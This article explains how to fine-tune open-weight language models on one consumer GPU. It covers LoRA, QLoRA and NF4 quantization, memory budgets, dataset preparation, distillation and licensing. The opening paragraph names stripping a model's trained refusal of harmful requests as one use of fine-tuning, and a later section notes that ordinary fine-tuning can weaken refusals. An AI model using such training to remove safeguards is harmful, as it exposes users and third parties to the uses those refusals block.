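# Fine-tuning open-weight language models on a single consumer GPU

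## Why fine-tuning a large language model used to need a server

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. People use it to give a model a new style, fit it to a narrow task, or remove a habit that its developer trained in, such as refusing harmful requests. Outsiders can fine-tune any open-weight model, one whose trained numbers (parameters) anyone may download, run and alter, if their graphics card (GPU) has enough memory. Until 2023, fine-tuning a large model required a server with several data-centre cards. Then a method called QLoRA reduced the memory needed so much that one gaming card can now train a model with 27 billion parameters. The number of bytes that a training run must hold for each parameter explains most of this change.

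### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights. The "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion parameters. The function takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again.

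Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model's probabilities fit real text. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the computer runs a batch of text through the model to get the probabilities for the next token at every position. The error at each position is called the loss, and it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The backward pass then works back through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

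The simplest optimizer would subtract a fixed multiple of the gradient. The usual choice for language models is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. With common settings, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

parameter ← parameter − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages smooth out noise between batches and keep the steps at a similar scale across parameters whose gradients differ greatly in size. The machine must hold these averages, two extra numbers for every parameter, for the whole run.

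Developers repeat this step over enormous amounts of text. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reports that the company trained its smallest LLaMA model, with 7B parameters, on one trillion tokens, and the 33B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion.

### What fine-tuning changes

That first stage yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Wing Lian, who maintains a fine-tuning program called Axolotl, put it this way in Latent Space's *The Busy Person's Intro to Finetuning & Open Source AI*: base models are good at "talking on and on and on". Fine-tuning picks up where the first stage stopped and runs the same kind of step on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the original parameters as Φ₀, the prompt as x and the answer as y. Full fine-tuning then looks for the change ΔΦ that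 makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ over all pairs (x, y), Σ over all answer tokens t, of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), computed with parameters Φ₀ + ΔΦ

This is the loss again with its sign reversed, counted over the answer tokens only. Nothing in the formula restricts what the answers contain.

The set of pairs can be tiny compared with the original training text. In *Alpaca*, a Stanford group (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) turned LLaMA 7B into an instruction-following model with 52,000 examples, which they generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500. Five members of the group then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The test was small, used single-turn requests and was judged by the model's own makers, but it shows how much a modest set of examples can change a base model's behavior.

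The backward pass and the update both need the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and returns only text, customers cannot compute gradients, so they can fine-tune the model only through a service the company chooses to offer. People who have the weights on a local disk can decide for themselves whether and how to fine-tune the model. When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, it granted access to researchers one by one, under a noncommercial licence. Llama 2 and later families such as Mistral and Qwen were released to the general public.

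### Twelve bytes per parameter

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so the machine has to hold four numbers for each: the weight, its gradient and Adam's two averages. In a common arrangement the weight and the gradient take 16 bits each, which is 2 bytes, while the averages take 32 bits each:

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 + 4 (Adam's averages) = 12 bytes per parameter

A billion parameters therefore take 12 GB, and 65 billion take 780 GB. *QLoRA* (2023), the paper in which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced the method of that name, reports that regular 16-bit fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B needs "more than 780 GB of GPU memory". The split into 12 bytes is a reconstruction, but its total matches the paper's figure.

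Training takes more than 12 bytes per parameter because that sum leaves out the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. Their size grows with the length and number of the texts in a batch. The 12-byte figure also varies with the setup. Some programs keep an additional 32-bit copy of the weights, which raises it to 16 bytes, and storing Adam's averages in 16 bits lowers it to 8. Hu and colleagues put the training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 1.2 terabytes, or about 7 bytes per parameter.

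NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 GB of memory (VRAM), and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 2B model fills the 4090 before any activations are stored. A 7B model takes 84 GB, slightly more than the 80 GB on an A100, the data-centre card that many researchers used in 2023. A 65B model would need ten A100s, two more than a standard server holds.

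Cost was less of an obstacle than one might expect from these numbers, at least for small models. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B model in three hours on eight rented A100s, for less than $100. But they still needed a server and software to split the model across its GPUs, and larger models cost more to fine-tune.

### Two savings, joined

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a pair of small matrices beside each weight matrix it covers. These added matrices form the adapter, which users can store as a separate file. A fixed weight needs no stored gradient or running averages, so almost every parameter takes 2 bytes instead of 12. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each, and the adapter file took 35 MB.

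Quantization reduces the remaining 2 bytes per weight by storing numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight takes half a byte. Engineers already quantized models to run them, but according to *QLoRA*, the existing techniques failed during training. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which are too far apart to record the small changes made in a training step. QLoRA avoids this problem by freezing the weights in a 4-bit format called NF4 and applying all updates to a 16-bit LoRA adapter.

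| Model size | Full fine-tuning (12 bytes) | Weights alone, 16-bit, as in LoRA (2 bytes) | Weights alone, 4-bit, as in QLoRA (½ byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 84 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 27B | 324 GB | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 33B | 396 GB | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65B | 780 GB | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 70B | 840 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |

The last two columns are minimums. The adapter, its gradients and averages, and the activations all need additional memory, and real 4-bit models take somewhat more than half a byte per parameter. *QLoRA* lists about 5 GB for LLaMA 7B, for example. Even so, Dettmers and colleagues trained the 65B model on a single 48 GB professional card in 24 hours, and the 33B model on one consumer card in under 12 hours. The 33B model scored 97.8% of ChatGPT's level on the Vicuna chatbot benchmark, but *QLoRA* warns that such benchmarks are not trustworthy, so the memory figures are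 more reliable than that score.

### From LoRA to the one-day challenge

LoRA appeared in June 2021 with GPT-3 as its main example, a model whose weights the public could not download. Hobbyists took it up only after Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Alpaca followed on 13 March, and within a day a public repository, *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), provided code to reproduce it with an adapter in under five hours on a single RTX 4090. A gaming card could therefore fine-tune a 7B model two months before QLoRA, which is consistent with the 14 GB in the table. In May, QLoRA raised the limit on the same card from models of about that size to 33B.

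Lian started working on fine-tuning that same March. He told Latent Space that he began with the Alpaca-LoRA code, but every public dataset had its own prompt format, and he had to retype the settings on the command line for every run. He wanted to keep the settings in a file that he could reuse and share. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository for his program, Axolotl, to 14 April 2023. By Lian's account, Axolotl supported QLoRA seven days after Dettmers announced the method.

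Later that year NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a contest to test what outsiders could do with all this. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*, by its organisers Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025), describes the rules. Between 25 July and 25 October, entrants had to fine-tune an open model from an approved list, on one GPU, within 24 hours. One track used a 24 GB RTX 4090 and the other a 40 GB A100. Entrants could use open datasets, or data made with the help of another language model, but nothing from ChatGPT or GPT-4. A third of the final score came from tasks the organisers published at the start, and two thirds from tasks they kept hidden until submissions closed.

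The contest drew 182 registered teams and 225 submissions. The organisers reran the training code of the top ten in each track, and every run finished within the limits. Two runs took around two hours, and most took 15 to 20 hours. At the rental prices of the time, $0.35 an hour for a 4090 and $1 for an A100, a 20-hour run cost about $7 on a 4090 and $20 on an A100, excluding earlier trial runs.

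The top entrants all used standard open-source libraries, not custom code, to fine-tune strong base models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B. They put most of their effort into choosing settings and training examples. Many other entrants trained too closely to the published tasks. Saroufim and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores on the published and hidden tasks (−0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track), and some models did no better than chance on hidden tasks. The winners had not led on the published tasks. More than half of the submitted software packages would not build, mostly because a library had changed since the entrant wrote the code, and about 30% of submissions ran too slowly to answer all the questions in time.

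In *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 70B, the largest model they could fit on the 40 GB card, in 16 hours with QLoRA and Axolotl. The run used 39.56 GB. To stay within the card's memory, they used a very small adapter and trained on one example at a time, none longer than 1,024 tokens. The 70B model beat the four smaller ones they tried.

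Daniel Han, who had worked on GPU algorithms at NVIDIA, told the (un)supervised learning podcast that the contest also led to a program called Unsloth. Han (2023) launched it on 1 December in *Introducing Unsloth*, with the headline claim that it made training 30 times faster. He claimed that the free version was twice as fast and used half the memory.

### The position in late 2026

The 24 GB card is still the reference point, and the models that fit on it have become much more capable. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* states that QLoRA can train Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, within 24 GB. This is plausible, since the 4-bit weights take 13.5 GB and leave around 10 GB for everything else. For plain LoRA, the guide asks for "more than 36 GB", but the 16-bit weights alone take 54 GB, so 36 GB is not a useful target for a buyer. The sample recipe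 trains on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The model can take in 262,000, but training on longer texts needs more memory. People without a suitable card can run the job in a free notebook on Kaggle, a Google service that provides two older 16 GB cards for up to 30 hours.

Inkling 2 Mini, a second model of about the same size, comes from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token but must store all 26.4 billion. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* reports that the model's 4-bit weights take up 14.4 GB and gives a measured peak of 21.1 GB for a training run on a 24 GB card. Both guides come from Unsloth, which makes the program they recommend, though anyone with the card can check a memory reading in minutes.

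Above this size, the spare memory shrinks quickly. NVIDIA describes experiments with 40B models on a single Blackwell GPU, a generation that includes the 32 GB RTX 5090 but also workstation cards with 96 GB. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a 40B model take 20 GB, so they should in theory fit on the RTX 5090. A 70B model does not fit on either gaming card, because its 4-bit weights alone take 35 GB. Unsloth (2025) says in its own timeline that Llama 3 70B first fit in April 2024, on 48 GB of memory.

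## Deciding what to teach the model and preparing the examples

The top entrants in the 2023 contest put most of their effort into settings and training examples, and the examples come first. Before collecting any, it makes sense to check whether a better prompt would do the job without training. Rewriting a prompt takes a minute, and the effect is visible at once. A fine-tuning run takes hours, and the altered model then needs testing, including on tasks it could already do.

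### When a prompt or a document search is enough

The easiest fix is a clearer instruction, perhaps with two or three sample answers in the prompt, or a different setting. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Its reasoning effort is set to "xhigh" by default, but Alibaba also provides medium and low settings. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. At the default setting, the model took 21 minutes and produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of output.

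The developer beyoru used training to address much the same habit. The model card *Kiwen-27B* describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained on long reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and warns that it is "not a broadly stronger model". It had mainly learned to stop reasoning and answer before its token budget ran out. According to *Kiwen 27B*, a copy of the card with the results, this raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.1% to 84.4%. Its score on an instruction-following test rose by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. A lower effort setting might have achieved much of the improvement without training.

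If the model lacks information, such as the contents of a company's files, the usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the documents into passages, searches for those closest to the user's question, and pastes them into the prompt. The search can match keywords or compare numerical summaries of meaning called embeddings. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RAG the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents. RAG's weak point is the search, because a model given the wrong passage will quote it. Splitting the documents can also separate two sentences that only make sense together.

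Fine-tuning is useful when the behavior is easier to show than to describe, or when the instructions would otherwise take up half of every prompt. Good candidates include an output format that must never vary, a house style, a narrow skill such as writing up medical consultations, or a language that the model handles badly.

### Adding new facts

Fine-tuning is a less dependable way to add knowledge. Guanaco 65B, a chatbot from *QLoRA* trained on about 9,000 conversations, could name the capital of Zambia. But when Dettmers and colleagues asked for the birth year of the singer who popularised "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning", it confidently named the wrong singer, Al Jolson, and gave Jolson's birth year. The conversations had taught it how an answer should sound, and it answered in that style whether or not it had the fact.

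Training on the facts themselves can work better. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, trained a 3B model on the amino-acid sequences of some 70,000 proteins, each paired with a human curator's description of the protein's function. They conclude that the model writes useful descriptions for "a substantial subset of proteins". They also list hallucination as a risk and want future versions to tie each description to evidence.

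*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), from KAIST, Samsung SDS and New York University, treats it as an open question whether a LoRA adapter can reliably memorise facts and return them, and notes that earlier reports of gains are hard to explain. New training can also overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on question-and-answer pairs does not directly address how a model finds and joins the facts when someone asks a question that combines several.

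Retrieval is also easier to maintain. When a price list changes, someone replaces a file, whereas a fine-tuned model has to be trained again and may still produce the old price. A team can also combine the two methods, fine-tuning a model to answer in the right form and using retrieval to supply the facts.

### A worked case: teaching Qwen to write Lao

Lao is a good test case for languages that a model handles poorly. It is closely related to Thai but has its own script and far less text online. Qwen3.8-27B answered in Thai when asked for Lao. A better prompt might get the model to use Lao script, but it cannot make the model fluent in Lao.

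Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how the company, which rents out computing for open models, used distillation to deal with this. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the training signal for a weaker one (the student). In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the student trains on them as if people had written them. Together AI used Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the teacher, and the task was translation into Lao.

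After training, Qwen3.8-27B reached 93% of the score of its teacher, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Lao translation. This number is relative to Kimi, so it depends on how good Kimi's Lao is, and Together AI evaluated its own work. Outsiders would have trouble checking the result with standard tests. *LaoBench* (2025) points out that multilingual benchmarks largely leave Lao out, while Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian have evaluation sets, and it provides a Lao test set to fill that gap.

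Together AI also checked the model's Thai and found it intact. Training a model to avoid Thai when asked for Lao could easily damage its Thai as well, and a Lao test alone would not reveal the damage. Anyone who fine-tunes for a new skill should measure the existing ability most likely to suffer, both before and after training.

The training ran on a hosted service, not a single card. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes the service as one where the customer writes the training loop and the company runs the hardware. The same model fits on a 24 GB card with QLoRA, and translation pairs are short, so training it at home looks feasible, but Together AI's result is not evidence that a home version would score as well.

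The teacher's share of the cost is easy to estimate. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* gives a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose someone wants 10,000 translations, with 200 tokens in and 300 out for each:

10,000 × 200 = 2 million input tokens → $4

10,000 × 300 = 3 million output tokens → $30

The total is $34, before any charge for training. If the teacher model writes out long reasoning before each translation, the total could be several times higher.

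A smaller project did use one card. KordAI trained *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B*, a Thai–English translator, with Unsloth and QLoRA on a 48 GB professional card, using about 8,000 pairs written by a DeepSeek model. It scored slightly below the unmodified Qwen3-8B when translating from English into Thai. The two projects differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one explanation is that Qwen3-8B already translated into Thai about as well as 8,000 pairs could teach it to. Testing the unmodified model first would show how much room there is for improvement.

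### Base model or instruction-tuned model

Many developers release both the base model and an instruction-tuned version, which they have already fine-tuned to hold a conversation, follow requests and refuse some of them.

Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko chose a base model because their task had one narrow, rigid format, and they wanted their examples to define it without interference from patterns learned in earlier training. They also had tens of thousands of examples, enough to teach the format from scratch. Someone with 500 examples of a company's preferred email style is better off with the instruction-tuned version, since 500 emails cannot also teach a model to converse.

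The drawback of the second choice is that fine-tuning can damage more of what the model already does well. Even harmless examples can weaken the refusals that the developer trained in, and skills can suffer too. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) records an attempt to make Qwen3.6-27B better at using one particular coding harness, the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. The original model solved 38 of 89 command-line tasks, while the fine-tuned version solved 25. A second attempt, with different training traces, solved 36. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between 38 and 36 means little, but a drop of 13 tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

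### How many examples

*QLoRA* contains the comparison people still cite on this question. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA models on eight public datasets. One was OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, from which they used about 9,000. Another was FLAN v2, a large collection of existing language-research tasks, from which they used 450,000 examples. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on 80 chat prompts, for which GPT-4 compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's.

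| Training data | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 65B | Chat score (ChatGPT = 100%), 7B | Chat score, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 63.4 | – | – |
| OASST1, about 9,000 | 36.6 | 62.2 | 87.0% | 99.3% |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 38.8 | 62.5 | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| FLAN v2, 450,000 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 44.8% | 48.4% |

For chat, the smallest set won by far more than the test's error of about 5 points. On the exam, FLAN v2 came first. Dettmers and colleagues attribute these results to resemblance, since many FLAN tasks look like exam questions and OASST1 looks like chat. So the examples must first look like the work the model will do. The exam scores also bear on the question of new facts. FLAN v2 added 9.4 points to the 7B model but only half a point to the 65B model. The larger model may have already known the material, or the smaller one may have mostly learned how to take the test.

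These results do not mean that size is unimportant once the examples suit the task. Kirkby and O'Neill (2025), in *Practical LoRA Research*, trained a 4B Qwen model to write up medical consultations from 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. Five automated checks, each pass or fail, graded every result. At 1,000 examples the models passed fewer than two of the five on average. From there the score rose with the logarithm of the number of examples:

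score ≈ a + b · log(number of examples)

Under this rule, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples helps as much as going from 15,000 to 30,000. All but the smallest adapters kept improving up to 30,000. A small trial could help you decide whether ten times the data would be worth collecting. You would train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, plot the three scores, and extend the line. However, the rule comes from one task at one company, and the line has to flatten eventually because no model can pass more than five checks.

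The task counts in some recent papers understate how much text the model was trained on. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) reports better scores on seven benchmarks from "just 1,200 curated tasks", including a rise from 5.6% to 12.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long command-line jobs. RadixArk used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks itself and learns from the scores, so each task produces many training texts. The run occupied 144 data-centre GPUs for 18 days. That is about 62,000 GPU-hours, or seven years on one card of the same type.

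### From a record to a training text

A dataset usually starts as a file with one record per line. For Lao translation, a record might hold two fields:

`{"request": "Translate into Lao: Thank you", "reply": "ຂອບໃຈ"}`

A model cannot train on this directly, because it reads a single stream of tokens. An instruction-tuned model expects its developer's chat template, an exact set of markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A program therefore renders each record into one string, with the markers in place. In the simplest layout, the record above becomes six pieces:

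| Piece, in order | Counted in the loss |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| Translate into Lao: Thank you | No |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | No |
| Marker that opens the model's turn | No |
| ຂອບໃຈ | Yes |
| Marker that ends the reply | Yes |

Templates differ between model families, and some add a system message or a space for reasoning. Unsloth advises running the finished model with the same template and end marker used in training, because a mismatch can produce garbled or endless replies. The end marker belongs in the loss so that the model learns to stop.

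The right-hand column shows the loss mask, which restricts the loss to the answer tokens, as in the earlier fine-tuning formula. The request is still part of the model's input, so it affects the probabilities of the answer tokens.

Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko mask the prompt in the standard way. They label each position, normally with the correct token, but set the prompt's labels to −100, which the loss function ignores. They also tokenize the prompt and the answer separately before joining them, so that the mask ends exactly where the answer begins. In conversations with tools, Thinking Machines masks the system prompt, the user's messages, the tools' output and the headers of the model's own turns.

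Without a mask, the model also trains to predict what users write. In Kirkby and O'Neill's data, a typical example had 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so five sixths of an unmasked loss would come from text that the model never has to produce. Across four datasets, Dettmers and colleagues got an average MMLU score of 38.6 when they trained on the replies only and 37.5 when they included the instructions. The gain is small, but masking takes no extra compute. For OASST1, they trained on whole conversations, including users' messages, and those models were their best chatbots, so training without a mask can still produce a good model.

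The mask is easy to leave out by accident. Unsloth's short recipe for Qwen3.8-27B takes text that the user has already rendered and has no masking step, so as written it also trains the model on the requests. Unsloth's recipe for Inkling 2 Mini adds one function call, which takes the markers that open each side's turn and masks everything outside the model's replies.

### Examples written by other models

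Few people have thousands of good examples, so many use a model to write them. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model wholly or partly generated. It says the method became successful with GPT-4-class models, and it describes GPT-3.5-Turbo as too unreliable to write or judge examples. The *QLoRA* results fit this claim fairly well. In that comparison, the three datasets that came from models older than GPT-4 all did worse on chat than the volunteers' conversations. Alpaca did best of the three.

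Even a strong teacher makes mistakes, so the better projects check its work automatically. The adapter *Qwen3.8 27B Lora 20260826* writes small GPU programs for a type of matrix multiplication, and its makers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the teacher. They kept an example only if the program compiled, gave numerically correct results and ran at least 5% faster than NVIDIA's library. Of 5,420 examples, 4,046 passed. Translation and email examples can't be tested this way, so a project's makers must read a sample themselves or have a second model grade the examples, which adds that model's errors.

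A student model could pick up its teacher's faults along with its skills. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested this in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained American open-weight models to reason better about finance, using outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model whose censorship rate was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students improved at finance and censored no more than before. This is reassuring about narrow training data, but it does not cover datasets in which the teacher answers political questions. The study also found that a model trained on its own outputs did as well as one trained on the Chinese teacher's, so an outside teacher is not always necessary.

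The student can also write the answers while the teacher grades them. In the method that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the student produces a reply and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then reduces the average of

log P(student) − log P(teacher)

over the student's own tokens. The student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, and Thinking Machines matched a reinforcement-learning result at a fraction of the cost. It is awkward on a single card, because the teacher has to be running too, and it needs the teacher's probabilities, which some hosted services do not provide.

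### Permission to use them

The student's licence often causes little difficulty, but the teacher's terms can be stricter. Willison notes that Qwen3.8-27B comes under Apache 2, which allows modification and commercial use. Taori and colleagues, however, kept Alpaca noncommercial partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the volunteers behind OASST1 could not use GPT models at all. It is unclear whether a private adapter for matrix programs competes with OpenAI, or whether its terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset someone else made.

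American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, while *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. Using an open-weight teacher avoids most of the difficulty, but some licences still set conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi, for example, requires attribution, although Together AI can have that requirement lifted for its customers. The safest course for anyone who plans to publish a model is to read the teacher's current terms before generating the data and record which model generated each example.

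### Duplicates and leaks

Repeated examples count several times in the loss, so the model becomes biased towards them and may memorise them. It also learns to reproduce the flaws in bad examples. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko removed duplicate proteins and every entry whose description amounted to "function unknown", because those entries would have taught the model to give evasive answers.

Some examples must stay out of training for testing, and the training set must not contain copies of them. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two texts are. Dettmers and colleagues used it to compare OASST1 with the chat test's prompts, read the closest matches themselves and found no overlap.

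Even after this kind of cleaning, a random split can put closely related examples in both the training and test sets. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko set aside 3% of their proteins at random. The same protein often occurs in related species with a slightly different sequence and almost the same description, so some test proteins probably had close relatives in the training set, and the scores may be too high. The matrix-program adapter was tested on whole search runs held out from training, which avoided this problem because attempts from one run tend to resemble each other. For customer emails, the equivalent would be to hold out all the emails from some customers.

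### Keeping a reasoning model's reasoning

Most ready-made datasets contain questions and finished answers, with no reasoning. A reasoning model trained only on these can learn to skip its reasoning, and then does worse on problems that need it. For Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth recommends mixing in examples with reasoning and keeping them to at least 75% of the dataset. Someone with 1,000 direct answers would therefore need at least 3,000 examples with reasoning. The original model can write those, which also keeps their style close to its own.

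Unsloth gives no experimental evidence for the 75% figure, so it is best to treat it as a starting point. The coding-harness results suggest that the form of the reasoning matters a lot, because the second attempt, which recovered most of the lost score, used reasoning traces from a stronger model. A user who wants short, direct answers and has no hard problems to solve can ignore the rule or turn the reasoning effort down.

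## Storing the frozen model in 4 bits

QLoRA stores the frozen weights on the GPU in 4 bits each and briefly expands them to 16 bits whenever they are used in a multiplication.

### From a weight to a 4-bit code

The program lays out the numbers of each weight matrix in one long row and cuts the row into blocks of 64. For each block, it then takes three steps:

1. It finds the largest absolute value, which becomes the block's scale *s*.
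2. It divides all 64 weights by *s*, so that every result lies between −1 and 1.
3. It replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed values and stores that value's place in the list, a number from 0 to 15, in 4 bits.

*LQ-LoRA* (2023), which builds on QLoRA, writes the third step as a formula. For a weight *u*, the code is the *i* that makes this distance smallest:

| qᵢ − u/s |

The qᵢ are the 16 values of the NF4 format. Rounded to four places, they are:

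−1, −0.6962, −0.5251, −0.3949, −0.2844, −0.1848, −0.0911, 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230, 1

To read a weight back, the program looks up the value and multiplies it by *s*. Here are two weights from a block whose largest weight is 0.08:

| Step | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | −0.050 |
| Divided by 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| Nearest NF4 value | 0.2461 | −0.6962 |
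| Multiplied by 0.08 | 0.0197 | −0.0557 |

The first weight comes back almost unchanged, while the second is off by 11%.

The small blocks limit the damage from outliers. If the largest weight in this block were 0.8, the weight 0.020 would become 0.025 after the division and be rounded to zero, the nearest NF4 value. With blocks of 64, an outlier can do this only to the 63 other weights in its block, whereas with one scale for the whole matrix it could do it to millions.

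### Where the 16 values come from

Most weights in a trained model are close to zero and large ones are rare, so their histogram resembles the bell curve of a normal distribution. *QLoRA* tests each neuron's weights in LLaMA 7B for normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test. At a threshold where 5% of normal samples would fail by chance, 7.5% of neurons failed, so the assumption is nearly right. Sixteen evenly spaced values would put half of them beyond ±0.5, where there are few weights. NF4 instead spaces its values closely around zero and farther apart towards the ends.

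The spacing comes from quantiles. The quantile Q(p) of a distribution is the point with a fraction p of the distribution below it, so for the standard normal distribution Q(0.5) = 0. In the paper's general formula for 4 bits, each value is the midpoint between two neighbouring quantiles:

qᵢ = ½ · [ Q(i/17) + Q((i+1)/17) ]

This symmetric version has no exact zero, and Dettmers and colleagues wanted one so that padding and other zero entries would come back without error. They therefore built the two halves separately, with seven negative values, eight positive ones and a zero between them. The published positive values match eight equal steps of probability, from 0.5 up to about 0.968. The program converts each probability to its quantile and divides by the largest quantile, 1.848:

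first step: Q(0.5585) = 0.147 → 0.147 / 1.848 = 0.0796

second step: Q(0.6169) = 0.297 → 0.297 / 1.848 = 0.1609

eighth step: Q(0.9677) = 1.848 → 1.848 / 1.848 = 1

NF4's good test results are a better argument for it than the claim in *QLoRA* that it is "information-theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights. *QLoRA* bases that claim on the idea that each of the 16 values should represent an equal share of the weights, but in practice the shares are uneven. The largest of 64 normally distributed weights typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and dividing by it squeezes the other weights towards zero. By a rough calculation, the value 0 represents about 9% of the weights and the value 1 less than 2%, where equal shares would be 6.25%.

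### Compressing the scales as well

Every block also needs its scale, and a 32-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds

32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight.

For a 65B model, that comes to 4 GB. Larger blocks would cost less but round more coarsely. QLoRA keeps the small blocks and compresses the scales in a second round, which the paper calls double quantization. The program groups the scales in blocks of 256 and subtracts their mean, because scales are always positive and would otherwise use only half of the available range. It then stores each scale in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant per group. The cost falls to

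8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits per weight.

The second round of quantization saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 GB for a 65B model. It brings storage down to 4.127 bits per weight, so a block of 64 weights that took 128 bytes in 16 bits now takes about 33. A 27B model takes 13.9 GB, compared with 15.2 GB without the second round. On a 24 GB card, that 1.3 GB can be enough to fit a longer training text.

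### One forward and one backward pass

The 4-bit codes are only a storage format, and all the arithmetic happens in 16 bits. Let X be the input to a layer, with one row per token, W the layer's frozen weight matrix, and L₁ and L₂ the two small matrices of the adapter. Leaving out a fixed scaling factor on the adapter, the layer computes

Y = X · dequant(W) + X · L₁ · L₂

In the forward pass, the program recovers the scales from their 8-bit form. It then turns the 4-bit codes back into a 16-bit matrix, multiplies X by that matrix, and adds the adapter's output. It can then discard the 16-bit matrix, so the card never has to hold the whole model in 16 bits.

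In the backward pass, the layer receives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Y. From G, the program computes three things:

gradient for L₂ = (X L₁)ᵀ G

gradient for L₁ = Xᵀ (G L₂ᵀ)

gradient for the previous layer = G · dequant(W)ᵀ + G L₂ᵀ L₁ᵀ

The third line contains W, so the program has to expand the codes a second time. The gradient passes through the frozen weights to reach adapters in earlier layers, but the program never computes a gradient for W. The optimizer then updates only L₁ and L₂.

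The example block shows why QLoRA does not update the 4-bit weights directly. The stored weight of 0.0197 would have to rise to about 0.0234 before a different NF4 value became the nearest. At a typical learning rate of 0.0002, Adam moves a parameter by roughly 0.0002 per step, so the weight would round back to its old value every time. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even 16-bit weights lose most of their updates to rounding if the program keeps no 32-bit copy.

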